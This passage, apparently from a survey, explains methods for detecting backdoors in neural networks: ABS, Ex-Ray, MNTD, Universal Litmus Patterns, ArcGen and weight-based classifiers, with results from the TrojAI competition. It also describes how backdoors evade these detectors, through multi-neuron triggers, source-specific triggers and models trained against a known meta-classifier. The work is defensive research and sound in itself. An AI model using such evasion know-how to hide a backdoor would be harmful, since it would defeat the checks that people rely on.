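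For source-specific triggers, ABS needs more than one image per label, because the trigger has no effect on most of the images. Liu and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network ten triggers, each of which made it classify images of one class as the next class, and supplied five more images per class. ABS reconstructed working triggers for nine of the ten and failed on the one that made the network classify horses as ships. But it also found a "trigger" with a 100% success rate in clean networks, again in the shape of antlers, because a pattern that only has to work on one class is easier to find by accident.

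### Thirty models from a public collection

Liu and colleagues then scanned 30 models from the Caffe model zoo, an online collection, without knowing whether any had a backdoor. Half estimated age group and half classified gender. In one age model, the reconstructed patch sent 88.1% of 1,000 test images to the 25–32 age group. The highest rate among the other 14 age models was 57%. Liu and colleagues call the first model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". Its accuracy was 71.2%, while the others averaged 75.3%.

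One gender model reached 85.9%, but this is much weaker evidence because the other gender models ranged from 55% to 83%, and with two labels a patch only has to move images across one boundary. The scan also cannot distinguish a trigger planted in the age model from a shortcut the model learned by chance.

### Comparison with Neural Cleanse

Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same networks, once with one image per label and once with the full training set. They averaged five runs because the method's results depend on random starting values. In one CIFAR-10 network with the target "aeroplane", 60% of the runs produced a pattern close to the real trigger, a yellow rectangle, and the other 40% produced a pattern that probably represented a wing.

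| Networks and triggers | ABS, one image per label: mean success of reconstructed triggers | Neural Cleanse, one image per label: networks detected | Neural Cleanse, full training set: networks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patches and perturbations | 98–100% | 7–27% | 60–73% |
| CIFAR-10, filters | 97–98% | 17% | 17–33% |
| GTSRB, patches and perturbations | 98–100% | 22–33% | 60–78% |
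| GTSRB, filters | 99–100% | 17% | 22–33% |

The GTSRB rows leave out a network that Wang and colleagues had backdoored for the original Neural Cleanse tests. Neural Cleanse detected it with the full training set but not with one image per label.

The columns measure different things, although Liu and colleagues present them all as detection accuracy. The ABS figures are the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers, while the Neural Cleanse figures count the networks for which it flagged the right target. A network with a reconstructed trigger that worked on 60% of images would count as 60% in the ABS average even if ABS failed to flag it. The advantage of ABS is probably real, given the gap between its success rates on backdoored and clean networks, but the table does not show how large the advantage is.

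The trigger sizes also favored ABS over Neural Cleanse. Most triggers covered about 6% of the image. On one type of CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. Wang and colleagues had measured a much higher limit on GTSRB, 19% of the image, so the limit depends heavily on the network and data.

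ABS was faster in every test that both methods completed. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network it took 115 seconds, compared with 330 for Neural Cleanse, and on a 110-layer GTSRB network it took 26 minutes instead of 14 hours. The times were much closer on the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, where ABS took 1,270 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 1,370. The running time of Neural Cleanse grows with the number of labels (ten in CIFAR-10, 43 in GTSRB), while that of ABS grows with the number of neurons. On a VGG-Face network with 2,622 labels, ABS needed about five hours, nearly all of it for the stimulation test. Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours, although Wang and colleagues had completed scans of networks with the same number of labels.

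Liu and colleagues describe ABS as independent of trigger size, but this holds only if the maximum mask size is large enough. With the usual maximum of 6%, reconstructed triggers worked on every test image when the real trigger covered 10% of the picture, but on only 33% when it covered 14%. With a maximum of 25%, they worked every time for trigger sizes up to 25%. A defender who does not know the trigger's size might choose a large maximum, but a larger mask can also contain large natural features.

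### Separating planted triggers from natural features

The TrojAI competition showed how serious this problem is. In its second round, the planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *EX-RAY* that, with a maximum mask size of 3,200 pixels, ABS could wrongly flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models. They also report that a 25 × 25 pixel patch showing a junco's eye and beak made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

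To compare a reconstructed trigger with the normal differences between two classes, Ex-Ray uses the activations in one layer, usually the second-to-last convolutional layer. Let *V* be the class of the original images, *T* the class that the trigger leads to, and *a*(*V*) and *a*(*T*) the activations for an image of each. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest mask *M*, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, such that

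(1 − *M*) · *a*(*V*) + *M* · *a*(*T*) leads to the label *T*

(1 − *M*) · *a*(*T*) + *M* · *a*(*V*) leads to the label *V*

In other words, exchanging the masked features between the two images also exchanges their labels. Ex-Ray computes one mask, *M*₁, from clean images of both classes. It computes a second, *M*₂, from images of *V* with and without the reconstructed trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if

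Σ min(*M*₁, *M*₂) > *β* · min(Σ *M*₁, Σ *M*₂)

The left side measures the overlap between the masks, and *β* is normally 0.8. Suppose a layer has five feature maps and *M*₁ = (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), which sums to 2.5. If *M*₂ = (1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0.2), its sum is 2.1 and the overlap is 1.9. That exceeds 0.8 × 2.1 = 1.68, so Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. If *M*₂ = (0, 0.2, 0, 1, 1), the overlap is only 0.2, and Ex-Ray treats the trigger as planted.

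The search can find different masks that have the same effect. Ex-Ray therefore also swaps features in each pair using the other pair's mask, and classifies the trigger as natural if the labels still change for more than 80% of the images. A model passes if all its reconstructed triggers are classified as natural.

Both directions of the exchange matter because a patch can change a label either by adding features of *T* or by suppressing features of *V*. In one clean TrojAI model, masks that only had to turn *V* into *T* had just one feature map in common, so a natural trigger would have looked planted. Masks that worked in both directions overlapped substantially.

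Liu and colleagues tested Ex-Ray on ABS's output for the TrojAI training sets of rounds 2 to 4. They chose large maximum sizes so that ABS would miss few backdoors and produce many false alarms. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Round and trigger | Backdoors caught, ABS alone | False alarms, ABS alone | Backdoors caught, with Ex-Ray | False alarms, with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
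| 2, polygon | 92% | 39% | 72% | 3% |
| 2, filter | 94% | 53% | 74% | 6% |
| 3, polygon | 93% | 41% | 79% | 9% |
| 3, filter | 85% | 66% | 59% | 8% |
| 4, polygon | 96% | 70% | 73% | 11% |
| 4, filter | 92% | 75% | 67% | 9% |

Ex-Ray removes most of the false alarms but also discards many real triggers. In the imagined repository of 100,000 models, where 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor, ABS with the error rates in the first row would raise about 39,500 alarms, of which 0.2% would be correct. Adding Ex-Ray would reduce the alarms to about 3,500, of which 2% would be correct.

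Liu and colleagues also report gains in overall accuracy of 17 to 41 percentage points, but these depend on the mix of clean and backdoored models. For the polygons of round 4, accuracy rose from 44% to 86%. Calling every model clean would have given 78%, because 504 of the 647 models were clean.

Ex-Ray does worst when the classes share features with each other or with the trigger. In one backdoored model it missed, the two classes differed mainly in having red or white borders, and the trigger was a red polygon. It also failed to clear a clean model whose classes were so similar that almost any small disturbance changed the label, including patterns that resembled neither class.

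Ex-Ray makes it practical to search for larger triggers. On CIFAR-10, ABS with a large maximum trigger size flagged all five networks with a composite backdoor, whose trigger combines natural objects, but it also flagged all 20 clean networks. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to four and still flagged all five backdoored networks. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) develops the method further for such large triggers. Its supplement reports an accuracy of 82.5% on the warping attack WaNet and 87.5% on input-dependent triggers.

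Liu and colleagues also tested the scanner on a network trained to make the activations of triggered images resemble those of the target class. The scanner detected the backdoor at every strength of this training that left the network usable. But at the highest such strength, it also wrongly flagged 65% of clean networks, and the attacked network's accuracy was 82%, down from 89% at the lowest strength.

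### The version for the TrojAI competition

The version of ABS that competed in TrojAI relied less on individual neurons than the original. Its search objective kept the term for the candidate neuron, but Liu added one that directly raises the target label's logit, as Neural Cleanse does. The search also looked for patches that move inputs from one class to another, because TrojAI included source-specific triggers. Liu and colleagues describe the stimulation test in this version as a way to narrow down the possible target labels.

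After tuning on the training sets, this version with Ex-Ray reached AUCs of 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90 on the hidden test sets of rounds 2, 3 and 4. Without Ex-Ray, ABS had scored 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55. The round 4 score is close to chance, probably because teams received only two to five clean images in that round, compared with 10 to 20 before. With so few images, a scanner could easily find a meaningless patch that worked on all of them. ABS took 337 seconds per model on average, and Ex-Ray added another 95. NIST, the US standards agency that hosts the leaderboard, warns that its results apply only to the datasets used and do not show a detector's general quality.

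Ex-Ray also works with other scanners. When Liu and colleagues combined it with Neural Cleanse in round 2, false alarms on the 552 clean models fell from 332 to 73, but backdoors caught also fell, from 180 to 127. Ex-Ray can only remove alarms, so it cannot catch a backdoor that the first scanner misses.

### Backdoors that need several neurons

The original experiments supported the single-neuron premise for the attacks they covered. Liu and colleagues found between two and eight compromised neurons per network on average, and any one of them was enough to reconstruct a working trigger. Using all of them together did not make the triggers look closer to the real ones. However, some of these attacks fit the premise by design. Liu's *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* presents both ABS and an earlier method of planting backdoors, Trojan Attack, which builds its trigger around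 chosen neurons. Three of the 177 networks came from that attack.

Liu and colleagues also trained three groups of CIFAR-10 networks to make the trigger's effect on individual neurons less conspicuous. The triggers still worked on every test image, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points. ABS detected all these networks, but it had to check the top 40 candidates instead of the top ten. This quadruples both the number of trigger searches and the chances of finding a convincing natural trigger in a clean network. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this setting.

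*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that a backdoor evaded ABS when the trigger required two features to appear together. If the target's logit rises only when two neurons are both highly active, varying one while the other stays at its ordinary level produces no peak. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) also notes that more advanced attacks might hide the connection between any one neuron and the backdoor.

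*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) argues that a trigger spread across the image can bypass ABS, and that ABS cannot detect a backdoor with several triggers for the same label. The second claim seems too strong if each trigger drives its own neuron, since ABS would need to find only one of those neurons. It is more plausible if the triggers share neurons or work only in combination.

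Liu and colleagues point out that ABS could stimulate groups of neurons with few changes to the program. However, the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and ABS cannot identify in advance which are worth testing.

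## Classifiers trained on how models answer chosen queries

Neural Cleanse and ABS both try to reconstruct a trigger, so they are limited to the kinds of trigger their searches can produce. A defender can instead train many models, some with backdoors and some without, send them all the same inputs, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their answers. The defender can then apply this classifier to a suspect model's answers to the same inputs. The approach assumes that a backdoor changes a model's outputs even on inputs without the exact trigger, and that these changes are similar enough across backdoored models for a classifier to learn them.

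Xu and colleagues call the general technique meta neural analysis. Other researchers had used it to infer a network's architecture or properties of its training data. The example models are called shadow models, and the classifier that learns from them is the meta-classifier. Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier receives only a model's outputs, whereas others, including several from TrojAI, take the weights as input.

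### How MNTD works

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) starts from a small set of clean data for the suspect model's task. The defender trains the clean shadow models on this data, varying only the random starting weights. The backdoored shadow models need triggers, and the defender doesn't know the attacker's, so each model gets a different random one. Xu and colleagues call this jumbo learning. The triggered version of an input *x* is

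*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · ((1 − *α*) · *t* + *α* · *x*)

The mask *m* and the pattern *t* work as in Neural Cleanse, except that *m* contains only 0s and 1s. The transparency *α* sets how much of the original input shows through the trigger. The defender also randomly picks a target label and the share of the data to poison, between 5% and 50%. In the image experiments, about four in five shadow triggers were squares of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, and the rest were faint patterns over the whole image.

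The defender then sends the same *k* queries to every shadow model *f* and joins the outputs into one vector:

*R*(*f*) = [*f*(*x*₁) ‖ *f*(*x*₂) ‖ … ‖ *f*(*x*ₖ)]

Xu and colleagues used 10 queries, so a model with 10 classes yields 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a network with two layers, converts them into one score, which should be higher for backdoored models.

Random queries reveal little, because backdoored models respond to most inputs much as clean ones do. MNTD therefore optimises the set of queries *X* and the meta-classifier's parameters *θ* together, which Xu and colleagues call query tuning. It minimises

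Σ *L*(META(*R*(*f*ᵢ); *θ*), *b*ᵢ) over both *X* and *θ*

The sum runs over the shadow models. The label *b*ᵢ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and *L* is a standard loss function. Each query starts as random noise and is updated by gradient descent, with the loss backpropagated through the meta-classifier and the shadow models. This requires white-box access to the shadow models, which the defender has, but the defender only needs to run the finished queries on the suspect model. When the queries were not tuned, the AUC fell by as much as 30%.

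### Training on clean models only

A defender could avoid choosing any triggers by training the meta-classifier on clean models alone and flagging whatever looks different. Xu and colleagues tested this one-class version as a baseline. It minimises

½ · size(*θ*) + (1/*ν*) · mean of max(0, *ρ* − META(*R*(*f*ᵢ); *θ*)) − *ρ*

Here size(*θ*) measures how large the parameters are, and *ρ* is a threshold that training pushes upward. The middle term penalises clean models that score below the threshold, and *ν* sets the strength of that penalty. A suspect model with a low score is unlike the clean examples.

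This objective's weakness is that it doesn't direct the queries towards differences that backdoors cause. On MNIST, the one-class version's tuned queries looked like digits, while the full version's contained small local patterns much like the triggers in its shadow models.

### Results on images, speech, tables and text

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, ten spoken commands, electricity records from homes and businesses, and film reviews. The attacker had half of each training set and the defender had a separate 2%, so the defender had 4% as much data as the attacker, although the paper's introduction gives this figure as 2%. With so little data, the clean shadow models for CIFAR-10 classified only 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean models.

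The meta-classifier was trained on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models. Each row of the table gives the AUC on 256 clean and 256 backdoored test models. Local triggers replace part of the input, and blended triggers spread faintly over all of it.

| Task | Trigger | MNTD | One-class version | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Local | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Blended | 1.00 | 0.50 or less | 0.90 |
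| CIFAR-10 | Local | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Speech | Local | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Speech | Blended | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Electricity | Local | 0.98 | 0.94 | Not applicable |
| Electricity | Blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not applicable |
| Film reviews | Local | 0.89 | 0.50 or less | Not applicable |

MNTD averages 0.97. The one-class version matched it only on the electricity records with blended triggers and did no better than chance on two rows, so most tasks require the backdoored examples.

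MNTD needs more than black-box access to test text models. Words are discrete, so gradient descent cannot adjust them gradually. Xu and colleagues instead tuned the vectors that the model converts words into and fed those vectors directly to the suspect model, which a service that accepts only text would not allow.

Training the shadow models takes most of the time. On MNIST, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds, for a total of about 14 hours on one graphics card. Checking a suspect model then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. At those speeds, MNTD saves time only if the defender has more than about 860 models trained for the same task to check. Xu and colleagues also report good results with fewer shadow models, 128 of each kind.

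### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, also optimise a few queries together with a classifier that reads the answers. They call the queries Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs). Their objective is

Σ *L*(*h*(*f*ₙ(*z*₁) ‖ … ‖ *f*ₙ(*z*ₘ)), *c*ₙ) + *λ* · Σ *V*(*z*ⱼ)

The *m* patterns are *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, *h* is the classifier, and *c*ₙ records whether model *n* has a backdoor. The added term *V* sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns, and *λ* sets its weight. The classifier has a single layer, so it is simpler than MNTD's. During training, the researchers switched off random neurons in the example models so that the patterns would depend less on the details of any one network.

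The example models differ more than the objective does. Kolouri and colleagues trained networks with near state-of-the-art accuracy, rather than weak ones trained on very little data, so a defender using their method needs a good training set for the task. They also used source-specific backdoors, each of which made a network classify triggered inputs from one class as another. The triggers came from 20 small patches, ten for training the detector and ten for testing it.

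With ten patterns, the AUC was about 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On GTSRB it was 0.96 for ResNet-like networks and 0.90 for VGG-like ones. On Tiny-ImageNet it was 0.94 with five patterns and 0.92 with ten. The test models for GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet had new pairs of classes as well as new triggers. A check on GTSRB took about 20 milliseconds, while a variant of Neural Cleanse that tried every pair of classes took about 30 minutes and reached an AUC of only 0.74 on the VGG-like networks.

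MNIST was too easy to show the value of the tuned patterns, since a classifier that used models' outputs for a single image of random noise scored 0.94. On GTSRB, classifiers using random noise scored at most 0.61.

Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collection of many possible triggers, so a network that has learned one of them as a key feature of some class will probably respond strongly to the pattern. If so, the method still depends on the attacker's trigger resembling the example triggers. Their tests support this to some extent. Patterns tuned on 7 × 7 pixel triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on GTSRB networks with 5 × 5 pixel triggers, and the reverse gave 0.80. When the sizes matched, five patterns reached 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the architecture.

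### The sampled triggers as an assumption

The distribution of triggers used in jumbo learning is a broad assumption about the attack, although Xu and colleagues describe MNTD as making no assumption about the attack strategy. In the main tests, the attacker and defender used the same sizes and kinds of pattern for local triggers, and the same poisoning rates. Xu and colleagues excluded exact duplicates, but the average of 0.97 still mostly measures how well MNTD recognises new examples of the kinds of attack it was trained on.

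They therefore also tested attacks that the shadow models did not include. MNTD detected backdoors triggered by apple shapes, hearts, watermarks and other patterns that changed many more pixels, with AUCs of at least 0.97 on MNIST and 0.89 on CIFAR-10. For all-to-all backdoors, which defeat Neural Cleanse, AUCs were at least 0.98 on images and electricity records. They were at least 0.93 for the Trojan Attack and for a latent backdoor that becomes active only after the user adapts the model to a new task. The meta-classifier evidently learned something more general than the appearance of small squares.

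None of these tests included source-specific triggers. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) reports that, on malware classifiers, MNTD had an AUC of 0.96 for a backdoor that worked on any malware but less than 0.56 for backdoors limited to one malware family. MNTD's shadow models contained only the first kind of backdoor. ULPs detected source-specific backdoors after training on examples of them, so MNTD may have failed largely because its shadow models lacked such examples. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

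Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not cover every backdoor and suggest extending the distribution when new types appear, which a defender can do only after learning of them. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* acknowledges a similar limit for its detector, since attackers can choose triggers from an open-ended range of inputs that no experiment could fully cover.

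### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows MNTD's queries and meta-classifier can train a backdoored model to evade detection. Xu and colleagues found that this worked more than 99% of the time, with little loss in the model's accuracy or the backdoor's success rate.

The countermeasure, MNTD-robust, gives the meta-classifier random parameters, keeps them fixed, and tunes only the queries. The defender can draw new parameters for each batch of suspect models without repeating the most compute-intensive step, training the shadow models. The attacker may know the whole procedure and even build a similar detector, but doesn't know which parameters the defender drew.

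MNTD-robust had an average AUC of 0.96 over the nine rows of the earlier table without an informed attacker, and 0.89 with one. It did worse under attack on all nine rows, with AUCs ranging from 0.76 on CIFAR-10 with blended triggers to 0.97 on electricity records with local ones. Xu and colleagues write that detection sometimes improved under attack, which is true only in comparison with the original MNTD. Each attacker in this test prepared against a single detector of their own, so the results may not hold against someone who prepares more thoroughly.

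ULPs also failed against an attacker with full access to the detector. But Kolouri and colleagues found that the answers of clean, ordinary backdoored and evasive backdoored models still formed distinct groups. A defender who expected this evasion could perhaps train a classifier to recognise it.

### Turning a score into a verdict

MNTD judges a single suspect model by comparing its score with a threshold. According to *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), the threshold is the median score of the shadow models in the meta-classifier's training set. MNTD also trains five meta-classifiers from different starting points and combines their decisions.

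This threshold can fail if suspect models tend to score differently from shadow models, which is plausible because suspect models usually have much more training data. Suppose the median shadow score is 2, clean suspect models score between 3 and 4, and backdoored ones score between 5 and 6. MNTD then flags every clean model, even though the AUC is 1.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* found that MNTD was unsuitable for judging a single model even when its AUC was good. The AUC itself fell sharply when the researchers slightly changed the detector's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They also tested Neural Cleanse and ABS, and concluded that MNTD appeared to be the least robust of the three and to need the most computation.

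### New architectures, data and tasks

Networks with different architectures can answer the same query differently even when none has a backdoor, so a meta-classifier may fail on an architecture missing from its shadow models. Xu and colleagues tested this with six architectures that classified photographs as dogs or cats, training the meta-classifier on five and testing it on the sixth. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, but these figures are imprecise because there were only 32 test models per architecture.

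Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ArcGen*, report a much steeper decline. They trained MNTD, ULPs and their own detector, ArcGen, on three architectures and tested them on the same three and three others. The table gives the AUC on GTSRB networks with BadNets backdoors.

| Architecture | Among the shadow models? | MNTD | ULPs | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
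| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

ArcGen passes the models' answers through extra layers meant to remove signs of the architecture. During training, a separate network is trained to predict the architecture from the output of these layers, while the layers are trained to make its predictions wrong. Another term in the loss makes the outputs more similar for models that have the same trigger and target but different architectures.

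The improvement is large but not uniform, and the results come from the paper that introduced ArcGen. Adding architectures did not reliably help. On EfficientNetB0, ArcGen reached 0.83 with shadow models of only ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, but 0.62 with the three architectures in the table.

Changes in the training method are harder to assess. Yang and colleagues tested the detectors on WaNet, the warping attack, which MNTD's trigger formula cannot represent. All three detectors had AUCs above 0.8 when the tested model's architecture was among those of the shadow models. But WaNet has its own training procedure, so a detector could be detecting that procedure rather than the backdoor. If so, it might also flag a clean model trained in an unusual way.

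Detection can still work when the defender's data differ somewhat from the attacker's. Xu and colleagues trained shadow models for MNIST on a different digit dataset, and the AUC stayed at 0.99 or above. For CIFAR-10 they substituted ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet, with rockets in place of aeroplanes and camels in place of horses. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for local triggers and from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended ones. Yang and colleagues tested a larger mismatch, with ten ImageNet classes for the shadow models and ten different ones for the test models. MNTD's overall AUC was 0.63 for BadNets and 0.69 for blended triggers, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for ArcGen.

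These detectors stop working entirely when the number of classes changes, because the meta-classifier accepts only inputs of one length. Ten queries yield 100 numbers from a model with 10 classes but 430 from one with 43. The defender then has to train a new detector, usually with new shadow models. An authority that commissions models for inspection, as in the mystery shopping scenario, can avoid these mismatches by choosing the dataset and architecture itself.

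### Fewer shadow models and larger networks

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, reduce the number of shadow models to about 20. Their detector, BPROM, shrinks images from an unrelated dataset and surrounds each with the same border of adjustable noise. It tunes the border to maximise the model's accuracy at sorting these images into their original classes. Huang and colleagues argue that this works less well on a backdoored model because its target class touches all the others, which distorts the boundaries between classes. A meta-classifier then classifies the model based on its outputs for the bordered images.

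BPROM had an AUC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 for both BadNets and blended triggers. Huang and colleagues give MNTD's scores as 0.92 and 0.955, respectively. These MNTD scores match the ones Xu and colleagues published for different networks, so the two methods were probably not tested on the same networks. BPROM also assumes that the backdoor sends every class to one target, and a source-specific trigger may not affect the boundaries in the same way.

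*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) proposes a detector that needs no data or shadow models. It queries the model's head, the part that turns internal features into logits. The defender doesn't need the weights but must be able to feed inputs straight to the head, bypassing the earlier layers, which an ordinary prediction service does not allow.

The largest networks Yang and colleagues tested were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The biggest, ViT-L/32, has about 300 million parameters. ArcGen learned only from smaller convolutional networks, but it still had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.88 on three vision transformers with BadNets backdoors. The suspect model can therefore be much larger than the shadow models, at least for a task with ten classes.

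This method is harder to apply to language models that generate text. Even for small image networks, training ArcGen's 1,536 shadow models took 48 hours on eight graphics cards. A language model also assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so ten queries to a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary would yield a million numbers for a single output position. The text model that Xu and colleagues tested was a small classifier with two possible answers.

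## Classifiers trained on model weights

MNTD and its successors classify a model from its outputs. A defender who has the model's weights can instead train a classifier on weights, using a collection of models labelled as clean or backdoored. This works only if planting a backdoor leaves a statistical trace in the parameters. When it does, the defender can screen a model without running it, having clean inputs or guessing the trigger.

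One such trace has a simple explanation. In many networks, the features that enter the last layer are never negative, because they come out of a ReLU. The last layer has one row of weights per label and combines the features with that row to produce the label's logit. With an input-agnostic trigger, the target must cover images of every kind, as in Hou and colleagues' account of IBD-PSC, so its row accumulates positive weights. Reese and colleagues describe a detector from the University of California San Diego that adds up each row and checks for an outlier with Dixon's Q, the gap between the suspicious sum and its nearest neighbour divided by the range of all the sums. If five rows add up to 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 3.1, then

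*Q* = (3.1 − 1.5) / (3.1 − 1.1) = 0.8

For five values from a normal distribution, *Q* exceeds 0.71 only about 5% of the time. A source-specific trigger should produce a weaker signal, since its target row has to respond to the features of only a few classes. An all-to-all backdoor has no single target row that would stand out.

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoored image classifiers from the TrojAI competition had larger weights than clean ones, as they might if reacting strongly to a small trigger requires larger weights. They measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that they were no better than chance for telling the two apart. However, a standard classifier given the norm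 of each tensor separately (a tensor is one block of parameters, such as a layer's weight matrix) correctly classified 64% of held-out models. The norms therefore contained some information about the backdoor, though nobody could explain well why.

### A classifier over single parameters

Huster and colleagues went on to use the parameters themselves as features. If *T* is the list of a model's parameters, the estimated probability that the model has a backdoor is

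*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*W* · *T* + *b*))

This classifier is a logistic regression. Training chooses a coefficient in *W* for every parameter, and a constant *b*, so that *p* is high for backdoored models and low for clean ones. All the models must have the same architecture, because position *k* in the list must refer to the same parameter in each one.

A network can have hundreds of millions of parameters, while the TrojAI rounds in the main tests supplied only about 40 to 120 labelled models per architecture. Huster and colleagues therefore discard most of the parameters. They first train a small classifier on each tensor and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best on held-out models. This prevents a table of word vectors with 20 million weights from crowding out a layer with 64 informative ones. Within those tensors, they rank each parameter by

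|AUC − 0.5|

where the AUC measures how well that one number separates the clean models from the backdoored ones. An AUC of 0.2 is as useful as 0.8, because the classifier can give the parameter a negative coefficient. The 1,000 highest-ranked parameters go into the logistic regression.

Many of these parameters could have been selected by chance. With 20 clean models, 20 backdoored models and 10 million parameters that vary independently and are unrelated to the backdoor, the best 1,000 parameters would still have AUCs of about 0.85 or more, or 0.15 or less. The method should therefore be judged on models it has not seen. It also needs a fair number of examples, which Huster and colleagues put at about 50 models per architecture.

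Two further steps make the models easier to compare. One is dividing each tensor by its standard deviation. The other, possible when all the models started from the same pretrained network, is subtracting that network's weights. If a weight started at 0.500 and ended at 0.502 in a clean model and 0.506 in a backdoored one, subtraction leaves 0.002 and 0.006. Subtracting before dividing means that each tensor is scaled by how much its weights changed in training rather than by how large they were originally. Subtraction alone cannot change whether a linear classifier can separate the two groups, because it shifts every model by the same amount. Omitting the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in one object detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round.

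### Neurons in a different order

The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Take a network with one input *x*, two hidden neurons with weights (3, −1) and output weights (2, 5). It computes

2 · relu(3*x*) + 5 · relu(−*x*)

which is 6 for *x* = 1 and 10 for *x* = −2. If the neurons swap places, the hidden weights become (−1, 3) and the output weights (5, 2), and every output stays the same. But a classifier that reads the first hidden weight now finds −1 where it found 3 before. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and training from random weights is equally likely to end in any of them. The differences between orders can then drown out whatever the backdoor changed.

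Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the numbers in each tensor, so that the first feature is always the tensor's smallest weight, the second is the next smallest, and so on. Both versions of the small network then have hidden weights (−1, 3) and output weights (2, 5). But sorting discards the information about which weights belong together. A network with hidden weights (3, −1) and output weights (5, 2) computes a different function, with an output of 15 for *x* = 1, yet it sorts to the same numbers.

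Sorting matters less for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little for neurons to swap roles. The table shows the linear classifier's AUC with and without sorting on two sets of image models. The first set comes from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition independent of TrojAI, and the second from TrojAI's round 11.

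| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge, MNIST | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, GTSRB | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

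It is unclear how much sorting pretrained models reduces detection performance. On the competition's test server, the sorted version scored 0.99 for round 11 as a whole, well above these figures, and Huster and colleagues do not explain the difference. In the question-answering round, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

The unsorted version can still detect backdoors in models trained from random starting weights. It scored 1.00 on the CIFAR-100 models, and 1.00 and 0.89 on the models in two TrojAI rounds. This may be because some backdoors shift most of a tensor's weights in the same direction, which would be detectable in any order.

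A defender can also build the symmetry into the classifier. A team at SRI International worked out which functions of *N* numbers ignore their order. Up to squared terms, they all have the form

*a* + *b* · Σ*xᵢ* + *c* · Σ*xᵢ*² + *d* · (Σ*xᵢ*)²

For *N* numbers, this function has four coefficients whatever the value of *N*, while a general function of this kind has *N*² + *N* + 1. SRI stacked layers based on the same principle into a network that takes whole weight matrices as input. In a TrojAI round on detectors of malicious PDF files, the network had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 when SRI used only histograms of the weights and their eigenvalues. But the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley reached 0.99 in that round by feeding simple summaries, such as means, norms and singular values, to an ordinary classifier. Means and norms do not depend on the order of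 the neurons, so using them avoids the problem that SRI's more elaborate network was designed to handle.

### How the TrojAI competition worked

All these methods need labelled models, and TrojAI was the main source of them. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors. NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories handled testing and evaluation. The teams that built the detectors included ICSI, SRI, Peraton and university groups such as Purdue's.

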